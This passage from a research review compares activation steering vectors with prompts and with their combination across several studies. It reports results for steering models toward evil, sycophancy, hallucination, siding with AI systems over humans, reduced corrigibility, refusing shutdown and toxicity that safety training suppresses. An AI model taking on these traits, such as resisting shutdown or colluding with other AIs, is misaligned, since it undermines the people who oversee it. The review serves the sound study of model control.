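λ is a small probe that computes a steering strength for each token from its activation. If w·h + b is 3 at a full stop and −1 in the middle of a phrase, the PSR model adds 3αv at the full stop and nothing in the middle of the phrase. Heyman and Vandeputte trained v, w and b either to minimise the squared distance between the steered and prompted activations or to make the prompted answer more probable. They trained only on answers in which the prompt had worked, so a PSR model could in principle outperform the prompt it imitates.

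The table gives average scores for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) at the same level of coherence as prompting. All the trained methods were optimized to match the prompted activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
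| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When the intervention acted at one layer, varying its strength from token to token added between 9 and 25 points. When it acted at all layers, varying the strength made little difference, and even constant vectors beat the prompt in two of the three models. For traits like these, ordinary vectors seem to trail prompts mainly because of how researchers build them and where they add them. PSR models at all layers also beat prompting on AxBench's concepts, though in the smaller of two Gemma models the answers became less relevant to the question.

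To measure how closely each method imitated the prompt, Heyman and Vandeputte divided its error by the size of the prompt's own effect. A value of 0 means a perfect copy, and 1 means no closer than without steering. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, single-layer methods exceeded 1 at the layer where they acted, then fell below 1 in later layers, which evidently made the steering's effect more like the prompt's uneven pattern. The PSR model at all layers had much lower error. From layer 10 onward, it matched the prompt more closely by this measure than other instructions written for the same trait did. Adding such a vector to the prompt should therefore work much like strengthening the prompt.

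The imitation was less successful on IFEval, a benchmark in which a script checks whether answers obey simple instructions. On its formatting instructions, prompting was more accurate than the best activation method in Gemma-2-9B (85.7% vs. 71.9%) and Phi-3-mini (72.5% vs. 69.0%), but less accurate in Gemma-2-2B (by 2 points) and Mistral-7B (by 7 points). For several instruction types, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that one direction per layer is not enough to reproduce the prompt's effect.

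Prompts do better on IFEval partly because they contain more information. Five of the twelve formatting types take an argument, such as the number of sections to write, and a single vector for "multiple sections" can't specify whether to write two or three. When Heyman and Vandeputte left these types out, PSR models at all layers, trained to make the prompted answer more probable, beat prompting in three of the four language models.

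### How one steered token can replace a prompt token

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, explain part of the similarity through attention, the operation by which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. An attention head gives each earlier token j a weight aⱼ and outputs the weighted average of their contents, sⱼ. Adding a prompt token p changes this output from

Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ to (Σ aⱼsⱼ + aₚsₚ) / (Σ aⱼ + aₚ)

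Steering an existing token n can produce the same output as adding a prompt token p. The weight of n must become aₙ + aₚ, and its content must become the average of sₙ and sₚ, weighted by aₙ and aₚ. If aₙ is 3 and aₚ is 1, for example, the steered token must have a weight of 4 and content that is three-quarters its original content and one-quarter the prompt token's. Zhu and Zhu proved that a vector with this effect exists for a single head, provided that the other tokens' activations stay fixed and some direction changes the token's weight without changing its content.

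This equivalence is local because the attention weights depend on which token is attending to the context. A vector that matches the prompt's effect for one token may not match it for another, and Zhu and Zhu show that the error grows at most in proportion to the relevant difference between the tokens. Longer prompts and steering more tokens both add conditions for the vector to meet, and in OLMo 3 7B the errors tended to grow with both. A layer also has many attention heads, and one vector may not meet the conditions for all of them. A long instruction is therefore much harder to copy with a vector than a single added token.

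### Steering a few tokens instead of the whole output

The attention result led Zhu and Zhu to test whether a vector, like a prompt, could act only at the start. Their method, prefix steering, adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four. They compared this with steering at every generated token in four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The target behaviours were safe responses to harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. They measured general ability by accuracy on the mathematics problems or on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

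The short interventions often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more accuracy. They also affected the format of answers that came after a long stretch of reasoning. However, Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths, each ten times the one before. The best strength for full steering may well have fallen between two of these, which would make full steering look more damaging than it has to be. A second steering method, which rotates activations to a chosen angle, gave broadly similar results with five settings.

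The lasting effect seems to conflict with the coin-toss experiments of Li and colleagues, in which a vector applied once lost most of its effect in two of the models as new tosses arrived. The difference may be that those tosses were supplied to the model, whereas here the model writes its own continuation. In one example, steering at the last prompt token led the model to begin with "Sorry", which then became context for the rest of a refusal. Zhu and Zhu could not determine whether the generated text or a lasting internal state carries the effect forward. If the text does, brief steering works much as a prompt does, by changing the context that later tokens attend to.

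Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors for this kind of use. Their prompt-only vectors act on a few tokens, typically the first two and last two of the prompt, and training sets both their direction and their strength. Bao (2026), in *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, points out that in chat models these positions usually hold formatting markers that are the same in every conversation. A fixed vector is therefore applied to nearly the same activations each time.

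On AxBench, prompt-only vectors scored slightly higher than vectors trained for every token, but the two differed far more in their effect on general ability. The table shows accuracy on a short set of school mathematics problems while the model was also meant to express an unrelated concept. The figures in brackets are ratings, from 0 to 2, of how well it expressed the concept.

| Setting | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
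|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompt | 61.0% (1.12) | 88.6% (1.33) | 93.4% (1.55) |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.3% (0.36) | 66.8% (0.61) | 79.2% (1.02) |
| Vector on all tokens | 5.6% (1.42) | 4.2% (1.35) | 6.9% (1.28) |

In the Gemma models, the prompt-only vectors preserved accuracy partly because they steered so weakly. These prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and steering four tokens had little effect on the concept score. The Qwen result is more persuasive, because the concept score fell by only a fifth while accuracy was more than ten times as high. Some of the measured loss of accuracy comes from the scoring, since Bao and colleagues marked an answer wrong when the model wrote correct code for the calculation but did not give the number. Even so, prompting preserved the most accuracy in all three models, and in Qwen it was also the best way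 to get the model to express the concept.

Bao saw this damage, for example, when he steered a Gemma model toward references to video and multimedia and asked it about a book on clear thinking. When he applied the vector to every token, the model said the book contained videos. When he applied it only to the prompt, the model described the book as a good basis for videos, which makes sense.

A case study of one concept in Gemma-2-2B suggests how this damage arises. The full-sequence vector made tokens attend heavily to the marker at the start of the text and less to one another's content, whereas the prompt-only vector left the attention pattern largely intact. For the same concept, the two kinds of vector had cosine similarities below 0.25. Bao and colleagues conclude that one can't simply apply a vector made for every token to only a few. Zhu and Zhu did roughly that with some success,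 but they computed their vectors at the last prompt token, where the steering began, and mostly targeted broad behaviours such as politeness rather than narrow concepts.

Bao and colleagues also paired steering with user requests to avoid the target concept. Steering prompts then scored only about 0.1 out of 2 on AxBench's overall measure. Vectors trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers scored higher, at 0.74 to 0.93 for full-sequence vectors and 0.46 to 0.78 for prompt-only ones. Halving the strength of the full-sequence vectors lowered their scores to between 0.05 and 0.17, about as low as the prompts'. The full-strength scores may be evidence of a separate route that text can't block, but simple addition could also explain the results, because a large push can outweigh an opposing instruction that a smaller one can't.

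### Which behaviours favour each method

If prompts and vectors have different strengths, comparing them by type of behaviour should reveal this. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. It compared difference-of-means vectors at layer 15 with a plain role instruction, using a judge model to score how strongly each answer showed the behaviour.

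| Type of behaviour | Vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak interpret this as a difference between dispositions, which a vector can strengthen, and knowledge, which it can't easily add. Their results suggest a combination in which the prompt supplies the facts and specific requirements and the vector strengthens a tendency. The arguments in IFEval's instructions support this view, since they are also information that a prompt can state and a general-purpose vector lacks.

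Zhu and Zhu's results suggest that steering vectors may be most useful where a model understands an instruction but tends not to follow it. Prompting worked well when they asked for the final mathematical answer in a box, while steering gave stronger control when they asked for plain text. They suggest that the models already prefer boxed answers, so the request for plain text has to overcome that preference. Steering also gave stronger control on safety, and prompting did well on sentiment and politeness.

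This division is not settled. The vectors' small lead on personality traits came with a large loss of quality. Across all behaviours, steering averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question, while prompting averaged about 88 and about 80. At equal coherence, the vectors might well have scored lower than prompting. The judge may also have rewarded caricature, as Bas and Novak acknowledge.

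The gap on public figures may also depend on the type of vector. In the same Llama model, Heyman and Vandeputte raised trait scores from 30.2 to more than 90 by training vectors and applying them at all layers. That gain is larger than the 38-point gap between vectors and prompts on public figures, but none of these studies tested whether the same changes help with imitation. The knowledge explanation also fits the archetypes less well, because vectors trailed prompts by 22 points there even though talking like a pirate takes little specialised knowledge.

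### What the comparisons predict about stacking

If prompts specify the task and vectors strengthen the behaviour, combining them should help most where the prompt specifies the task but the behaviour is still too weak. In Bas and Novak's study, prompts for public figures and personality traits already scored nearly 90 out of 100, so a vector could add little. Prompts for misalignment behaviours scored 69.4, which leaves much more room for improvement.

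Average scores can't show how much adding a vector would improve on a prompt alone. Suppose a prompt and a vector each succeed on 70% of questions. If they fail on the same questions, choosing the better method for each question still gives 70%. If their failures are independent, it gives 91%. None of these comparisons reports how often both methods fail on the same question. Using both at once could also do better or worse than choosing between them, because each changes the conditions under which the other works.

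Bas and Novak compared prompts and vectors as alternatives, as did Zhu and Zhu, and Bao and colleagues paired vectors only with prompts that opposed them. Only Heyman and Vandeputte also combined a prompt and a vector for the same behaviour. On IFEval, adding a vector to the instruction raised accuracy in nearly every case, but made several models somewhat less coherent. Accuracy also rose with PSR models trained to copy the prompt's own activations, so even a vector that largely repeats a prompt can be worth adding when the prompt alone is too weak.

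## Experiments scored on fixed answers

Having the model choose between two fixed answers is a simple way to test whether the effects of a prompt and a steering vector add. Researchers read the probability of each answer from the logits, so they need neither a judge model nor generated text. Each question needs only one pass through the model, so it takes little compute to run all four conditions (neither method, each alone, and both) required to test for an interaction. Fixed-answer experiments can't establish whether a combination keeps free text coherent, because a model may still choose a sensible answer under steering that would make a paragraph incoherent.

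Two early studies of combinations, both from 2023, used Llama 2 and the original LLaMA. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The studies' designs are still useful, and later researchers have repeated parts of them.

### System prompts and vectors in Llama 2

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced CAA in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Many later papers cite the first author as Rimsky. For each of seven behaviours, they collected between 290 and 1,000 two-choice questions and turned each question into two prompts that differ only in the final letter, A or B. One letter marks the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other marks the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the two prompts' activations at that letter. Because the rest of the text is the same in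 both prompts, most unrelated differences cancel.

They then tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 new questions per behaviour. They tried every combination of three system prompts (one for the behaviour, one against it, and none) and three steering strengths (−1, 0 and 1), adding the vector at layer 13 to every token after the user's prompt. The system prompts were short, such as "You are myopic and only care about immediate short-term reward". The score is the average probability of the answer showing the behaviour.

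Among the behaviours, AI coordination means siding with other AI systems over humans, corrigibility means accepting correction, and myopic reward means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The label "survival instinct" is misleading, because a high score means the model accepts being shut down.

| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt for | Vector added | Both for | Prompt against | Vector subtracted | Both against |
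|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Myopic reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
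| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

When the prompt and the vector were both used to increase a behaviour, the combination scored 0.09 to 0.15 higher than the better single method on five of the seven behaviours. It scored lower on sycophancy (0.63, against 0.67 for the prompt alone) and refusal (0.92 against 0.95). When both were used to reduce a behaviour, the combination did better than either method alone on four behaviours, clearly on corrigibility and refusal but by 0.02 or less on myopic reward and sycophancy. With 50 questions, completely flipping two answers changes the average by 0.04, so the small differences are weak evidence.

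These results show only that the combination beats each part at the same settings, which is the weakest test of a combination. The grid stops at a strength of 1, so a stronger vector alone might have matched the pair. A better prompt alone might have too, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they could try only a few. They also compared layers using the test questions, which may have slightly inflated the vectors' scores.

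The two losses seem to have different causes. The sycophancy vector lowered the score even without a prompt, from 0.63 to 0.60, which would explain why the pair did worse than the prompt alone. The refusal vector raised the score from 0.78 to 0.86 on its own, but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.92 when added to a prompt that was already producing refusals.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the refusal result. A difference-of-means vector moves activations that lack a behaviour toward those that show it, but it may harm activations that already show it. When the paper tested vectors only on questions that the unsteered model already got right, some vectors made the answers worse. Vectors don't always do harm when added to a strong prompt, though. The corrigibility and myopic-reward vectors raised prompted scores of about 0.8 by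 0.14 and 0.13.

### Checking the additive rule

The grid allows a rough check of the rule that prompts and vectors add in log-odds. The prediction for a pair is

L(both) = L(prompt) + L(vector) − L(neither)

When both methods push toward corrigibility, the predicted score is 1.32 + 1.59 − 0.28 = 2.63, or a probability of 0.93. The next table applies the rule to all four ways of pairing a prompt with a vector. Each cell gives the predicted score, then the observed one. The predictions are this report's own calculations from the paper's published averages.

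| Behaviour | Both for | Both against | Prompt for, vector subtracted | Prompt against, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.43 |
| Corrigibility | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.41 / 0.32 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.81 / 0.59 |
| Hallucination | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.35 / 0.42 | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.73 / 0.68 |
| Myopic reward | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.78 / 0.48 | 0.60 / 0.52 |
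| Survival instinct | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Sycophancy | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| Refusal | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.51 / 0.41 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.83 |

When both methods push toward the behaviour, the rule predicts the pair's score well, with an average error of 0.03 and an error of at most 0.01 for four behaviours. Adding the gains in probability instead would about double the average error and predict impossible scores of 1.05 for corrigibility and 1.03 for refusal. The pair scored higher than the rule predicts on hallucination and myopic reward, and lower on refusal.

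On hallucination, the prompt alone slightly lowered the score, but adding it to the vector raised the score by 0.09. This looks like a real interaction between the two methods, although the experiment used one prompt and 50 questions.

The rule is less accurate in the other three columns, where the average error is between 0.06 and 0.11. The largest error is for myopic reward. Subtracting the vector lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.44 without a prompt, but from 0.81 to 0.48 with the prompt for the behaviour. The vector's effect was evidently not a fixed shift in the log-odds of the average score.

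The rule may still hold on individual questions, because averaging over questions with different starting points can distort the comparison. The Llama 2 grid roughly agrees with Bigelow and colleagues' results when both methods push toward the behaviour, but it is too coarse to confirm them.

### Worked examples instead of instructions

Panickssery and colleagues used system prompts because worked examples had steered the model less well in their first trials. *Steering Llama-2 with Contrastive Activation Additions* (Alex Turner, 2024), a post about the same project, shows some of the results with examples. The team gave Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat sycophantic examples, non-sycophantic examples or no examples, and varied the strength of a sycophancy vector. Each chart plots probability against vector strength, with one line for each of the three conditions. The lines are roughly parallel,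 which Turner reads as evidence that the effects of the two methods add together.

The charts cover only one behaviour, and in the 7B model the sycophantic examples had almost no effect, so there was little for the vector to add to. Under the log-odds rule, the lines should also draw slightly closer together near the top instead of staying parallel in probability, though the difference is small enough to miss by eye. For example, an increase of 0.5 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.60 by 0.11 but a probability of 0.80 by only 0.07.

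A second study from 2023, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues), found much less benefit from combining the methods. The researchers tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. While the model generated text, they moved the output of each selected head toward its average for true answers, by 15 times the standard deviation along that direction.

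The test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model picks from fixed answers in one part and writes its own in the other, where two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judge whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. The main score is the share of answers judged true multiplied by the share judged informative, so a model can't do well by always declining to comment. For a fair comparison, the intervention and the worked examples drew on the same 5% of the questions.

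| Setting | True | True × informative | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Worked examples | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Both | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

On fixed answers, the combination scored the same as the worked examples alone. This is weak evidence about how the two methods interact, because the intervention alone had almost no effect there. In free text, the combination gave true answers 4 points more often than the worked examples alone, but its main score was only 1.9 points higher because some answers became less informative.

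If the two methods' effects had added in log-odds, about 67% of the free-text answers would have been true, well above the observed 53.5%. Perhaps the examples and the intervention corrected many of the same mistakes, since both drew on the same questions. Averaging over easy and hard questions could also explain part of the shortfall. The combination beat the better single method, but by much less than expected from their separate effects.

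### Vectors on top of fine-tuning

These studies also tested whether a vector can add to the effect of fine-tuning, which isn't itself a steering method. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the questions they had used to build the vectors, once toward each behaviour and once away from it. They then had GPT-4 rate the model's free-text answers from 0 to 10. The vector had a further effect in both directions for three of the seven behaviours: corrigibility, hallucination and myopic reward. For myopic reward, fine-tuning alone scored 3.50, the vector alone 4.38 and both together 6.16.

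Adding the refusal vector to the model fine-tuned to refuse lowered the score from 5.34 to 4.42. The vector had a similar effect when combined with the system prompt, so the problem may be adding it to a model that already refuses, whether through prompting or fine-tuning.

On fixed answers, the same fine-tuned model scored at least 0.80 on six of the seven behaviours without a vector, which left little room for improvement. Adding a vector changed no score by more than 0.04. For myopic reward, the score was 0.99 with and without the vector, although the vector had greatly strengthened the behaviour in free text. A vector can therefore look redundant on a fixed-answer test simply because the scores are already near the top of the scale.

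Turner's post reports a stronger result for sycophancy. Claude 2 judged 8% of the original model's free-text answers sycophantic, 12.5% after fine-tuning, 22% with the vector and 32.5% with both. Using both added 24.5 percentage points, while the separate gains add up to 18.5. Turner calls this superadditive, but warns that it is one data point and expects the effects to fall slightly short of the sum in general. The apparent synergy nearly disappears in log-odds, where adding the two effects predicts 31.7%, close to the observed 32.5%.

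The published paper shows no such effect. Its model fine-tuned toward sycophancy scored 0.00 in free text both with and without the vector. That model reached only 44% accuracy on the fixed-answer test, whereas the model in the post exceeded 95%, so the paper's fine-tuning may have failed. The two results are too different to support any conclusion about how fine-tuning and sycophancy vectors combine.

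Li, Patel and colleagues also applied their intervention to Alpaca and Vicuna, which other groups had fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B to follow instructions. It raised the main TruthfulQA score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna. In a comparable test on the original LLaMA-7B, the score rose only from 30.5% to 42.3%. The effect was larger in the fine-tuned models even when measured in log-odds, but the researchers computed new directions for each model, so the intervention itself also differed. It disturbed the fine-tuned models more, raising cross-entropy by 0.36 in Alpaca and 0.73 in Vicuna, compared with 0.25 in LLaMA-7B.

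### A repeat with Gemma

In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) repeated the three-prompt design on a newer model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, with six of the seven behaviours and 50 test questions for each. They wanted to compare vectors with a new method that changes the direction of the push to suit each activation. For every prompt condition, they chose the layer and strength that worked best on 50 separate questions. The table shows the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, using an ordinary difference-of-means vector and a prompt that encourages the behaviour.

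| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 6.3% | 8.4% | 33.2% | 37.1% |
| Corrigibility | 43.5% | 72.3% | 46.8% | 72.1% |
| Hallucination | 28.8% | 19.6% | 47.2% | 44.5% |
| Myopic reward | 23.6% | 100.0% | 60.1% | 100.0% |
| Survival instinct | 67.1% | 90.7% | 67.0% | 90.4% |
| Sycophancy | 53.4% | 56.5% | 53.3% | 56.5% |

The pair beat the better single method only on AI coordination. On corrigibility, myopic reward, survival instinct and sycophancy, tuning selected the smallest strength on the list, 0.01, which in effect turned the vector off. The new method did little better than the ordinary vector in this comparison. It gained more than 0.2 points over the better single method only on AI coordination, where it scored 38.5% against 35.6%.

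This comparison is fairer than the one in Llama 2 because each method and the pair could use its best strength. The results are also less favourable to combining. For myopic reward, the prompt alone reached 100%, so combining could not raise the score. For hallucination, the prompt backfired, lowering the score by 9 points on its own and by almost 3 when added to the vector. The apparent synergy between the hallucination prompt and vector in Llama 2 did not recur.

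Three rows used the same vector layer and strength with and without the prompt: AI coordination, hallucination and sycophancy. The strength for sycophancy was only 0.01, so only the other two are useful for checking the additive rule. The rule predicts 40% for AI coordination, where the prompt and vector together scored 37%, and 35% for hallucination, where they scored 45%.

The additive rule can't explain the result for a prompt against corrigibility. The prompt lowered the score to 0.05%, and adding the vector raised it to 33.8%, an increase of almost 7 in log-odds. Without a prompt, the vector added only 0.13 at the same layer and strength.

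The vector may have made Gemma choose more randomly between the two letters rather than making it more corrigible. That would pull any very low score toward 50%, much as overly strong vectors did in the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues. The other results fit this pattern. Across the three prompt conditions, seven unsteered scores were already above 50%, and the vector raised none of them by more than 0.3 points. Eleven were below 50%, and the vector raised ten of them, to between 33% and 60%.

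This explanation is speculative, but it shows that partial success and guessing can produce the same score on fixed answers. Testing a vector in both directions helps tell them apart, since guessing can't push the score both up and down. Most of the Llama 2 vectors passed this test, and several pairs there scored above 0.9, which guessing couldn't produce either.

How researchers build the vector may also affect what it adds to a prompt. Braun and colleagues built some of their vectors from contrasting instructions or sets of five worked examples rather than from contrasting answer letters. Each type of vector had a positive effect on average, though the size varied. A vector built from an instruction might well duplicate more of that instruction's effect when the two are combined, but the Llama 2 and Gemma grids can't test this because their vectors came from contrasting answers.

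### From fixed answers to free text

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested more thoroughly whether fixed-answer results carry over to other measures, though it did not combine vectors with prompts. It applied CAA to the original seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect on validation questions among those that kept accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within a set limit. Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions.

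The average gain was almost the same on new fixed-answer questions (0.124) as on the validation questions (0.125). Random vectors of the same length had an average effect close to zero. When a loss of up to 3 percentage points in accuracy was allowed, 48 of 55 settings still had a statistically clear effect. These included pushes both toward and away from the behaviours, so random guessing can't explain the effects.

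Raj also used fixed answers to test how well the angle between two vectors predicts interference, by steering one behaviour and measuring another. In a linear model, the side effect should follow the cosine between the two vectors. Over 1,176 measurements the correlation was only 0.29, and the absolute size of the cosine hardly predicted the size of the side effect, so cosine similarity is a poor substitute for measuring interference directly. The layer mattered more. Adding a vector one-fifth as long as a typical activation changed the other behaviours by 0.036 on average at about 42% of the model's depth, but by no more than 0.016 at the other depths tested.

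The vectors were less reliable in free text. Raj tested three behaviours with 24 open questions each, using the settings chosen under the 3-point limit. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 4, without labels showing which came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
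| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy vectors worked in both directions. Adding the refusal vectors slightly reduced refusal, and the hallucination vectors increased hallucination whether Raj added or subtracted them. There were few questions and no human checked the judge's ratings, but the results differed sharply from the fixed-answer results. If a vector that reliably changes the chosen letter can fail in an open answer without any prompt, a pair's advantage on fixed answers may not carry over to free text either.

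General ability can suffer in ways that fixed-answer tests miss. Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on a two-choice version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that the average probability of the right answer stayed between 0.57 and 0.65, compared with 0.63 without steering. Larger strengths damaged free text, however, so they limited the strengths they used. In Raj's study, accuracy on written solutions to school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average, even though the chosen settings had met the limit on the three fixed-answer tests. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by an average of 6.6%.

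Raj compared 288 sets of three answers, each with one unsteered answer and one for each direction of steering. In 12 sets, at least one answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when Raj subtracted the refusal vector and five when Raj added the hallucination vector. Raj removed these sets before judging, so the free-text averages leave out some of the worst failures.

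## Experiments that measure control and text quality together

Researchers can tell whether a combination keeps free text coherent only if they let the model write freely and score both the target behaviour and the quality of the text. Two studies, one of summaries and one of instruction following, did this for prompts combined with steering vectors. In both, adding a vector to a prompt usually increased control, with little loss of quality at moderate strengths. Neither study compared the combination with the best single method at equal quality, so a better prompt alone might have done as well.

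### Steering summaries

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) reports experiments on steering summaries written by thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. (Braun and Eickhoff also worked on the earlier study of unreliable vectors.) The models summarised chat conversations in one sentence, news articles in three and long scientific papers in ten. The researchers tried to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, and usually tested each setting on 250 texts.

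They used ordinary difference-of-means vectors, as in CAA. For most properties, they built the vector from 100 pairs of texts that another language model had written to differ mainly in that property. They added the vectors at middle-to-late layers, chosen by rule of thumb, and tried eleven strengths from −5 to 5.

The neutral prompt was only a request for a summary. The prompt for positive sentiment added "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints", and the prompt for negative sentiment added a phrase requesting negative consequences and criticism. The hybrid condition used the positive prompt with every positive steering strength, the negative prompt with every negative strength, and the neutral prompt at a strength of 0.

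The researchers scored the results automatically. For sentiment, they used a word list and a classifier, both on a scale from −1 to 1. For readability, they used two measures, including a model that estimates the US school grade a text suits. They judged quality by perplexity, by the share of two-word sequences that were distinct (which falls when the text repeats itself), and by how similar the text was to a reference summary in wording and meaning.

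The table shows results for the single methods on news articles in Llama 1B, one of the smallest models. For readability, "prompt for" means prompting for simple language, so a lower grade there means more control.

| Property | Vector, −2 | Vector, −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt for | Vector, 1 | Vector, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic score | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
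| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| School grade | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

At a strength of 1, the vector had about the same effect as the prompt. At a strength of 2, it changed topic and sentiment much more, but the summaries became harder to read again, probably because some of them were breaking down. The prompt was better at making the language more complex. Both methods worked better in larger models, but prompting improved more with size, and Braun and colleagues judged the two about equal in those models.

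### What the pair added

The hybrid gave stronger control than the vector alone on all four properties. The difference was clearest for sentiment in Gemma 12B. With the matching prompt, a vector strength of 0.5 in either direction moved average sentiment to about 0.5 or −0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5. The gap narrowed at higher strengths, as expected on a scale that ends at 1.

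This advantage, which Braun and colleagues call synergistic, could be just the sum of the prompt's and the vector's separate effects. In their side-by-side charts, a vector at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment by less than 0.25 on its own, and adding the prompt more than doubled the shift. In Llama 1B, the prompt alone moved sentiment up by 0.35 or down by 0.22, and prompts had larger effects in the 3B and 8B models. If the prompt in Gemma 12B contributed about 0.3 and the vector about 0.2, they would reach 0.5 together without any interaction.

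The layout of the hybrid charts also makes the vector look more powerful than it is. The prompt changes when the vector's strength goes from 0 to 0.5, so that step includes the prompt's entire effect as well as the effect of a weak vector. Braun and colleagues observed an especially large change in readability at this step.

Their sample summaries show how far a moderate hybrid can change the style. In one news article, the president of the World Bank warned that the United States was days away from causing a global economic disaster unless politicians raised the debt limit. With the prompt for simple language and a strength of 1, Llama 3B wrote that the country was "close to causing a big economic problem" if politicians didn't fix the limit. With the prompt for complex language and a strength of −1, it wrote that the United States "is precipitating a global economic calamity". The second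 version turned a conditional warning into a statement of fact, although the paper presents both as changes of style that keep the story intact.

Toxicity, which safety training suppresses, rose at moderate steering strengths only when a prompt and a steering vector were both used to increase it. Steering for toxicity also damaged the text more than steering for any other property tested.

Steering with a vector for topic, sentiment or readability hardly changed the scores for the other two properties until the quality of the text began to break down. This is encouraging for controlling several of these properties at once, but the study never applied two vectors together.

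### How steered summaries fail

Text quality fell sharply in every model once the steering strength went above 2 or below −2. Braun and colleagues describe how the model first invents facts that suit the steering target, then at higher strengths repeats words associated with the vector. Strong vectors reduced quality less in larger models.

Factual errors had already increased at a strength of 1.5 in either direction. People checked 25 news summaries per setting and found that those from the unsteered Llama 1B contradicted the article 4 times. The count rose to 10 at −1.5 and 9 at 1.5 with the sentiment vector, and to 7 and 5 with the readability vector. In Llama 8B, the sentiment vector raised the count from 1 to 3 at −1.5 and 4 at 1.5. The samples are small, and the check covered only vectors used without matching prompts, so it doesn't measure how often a hybrid produces invented facts.

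Steering sentiment is riskier than steering readability because sentiment depends on a summary's content as well as its wording. One article described criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights in Ukrainian airspace after the loss of flight MH17. Llama 1B's unsteered summary stated that the airline had been forced to backtrack. With steering toward positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the summary stated that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

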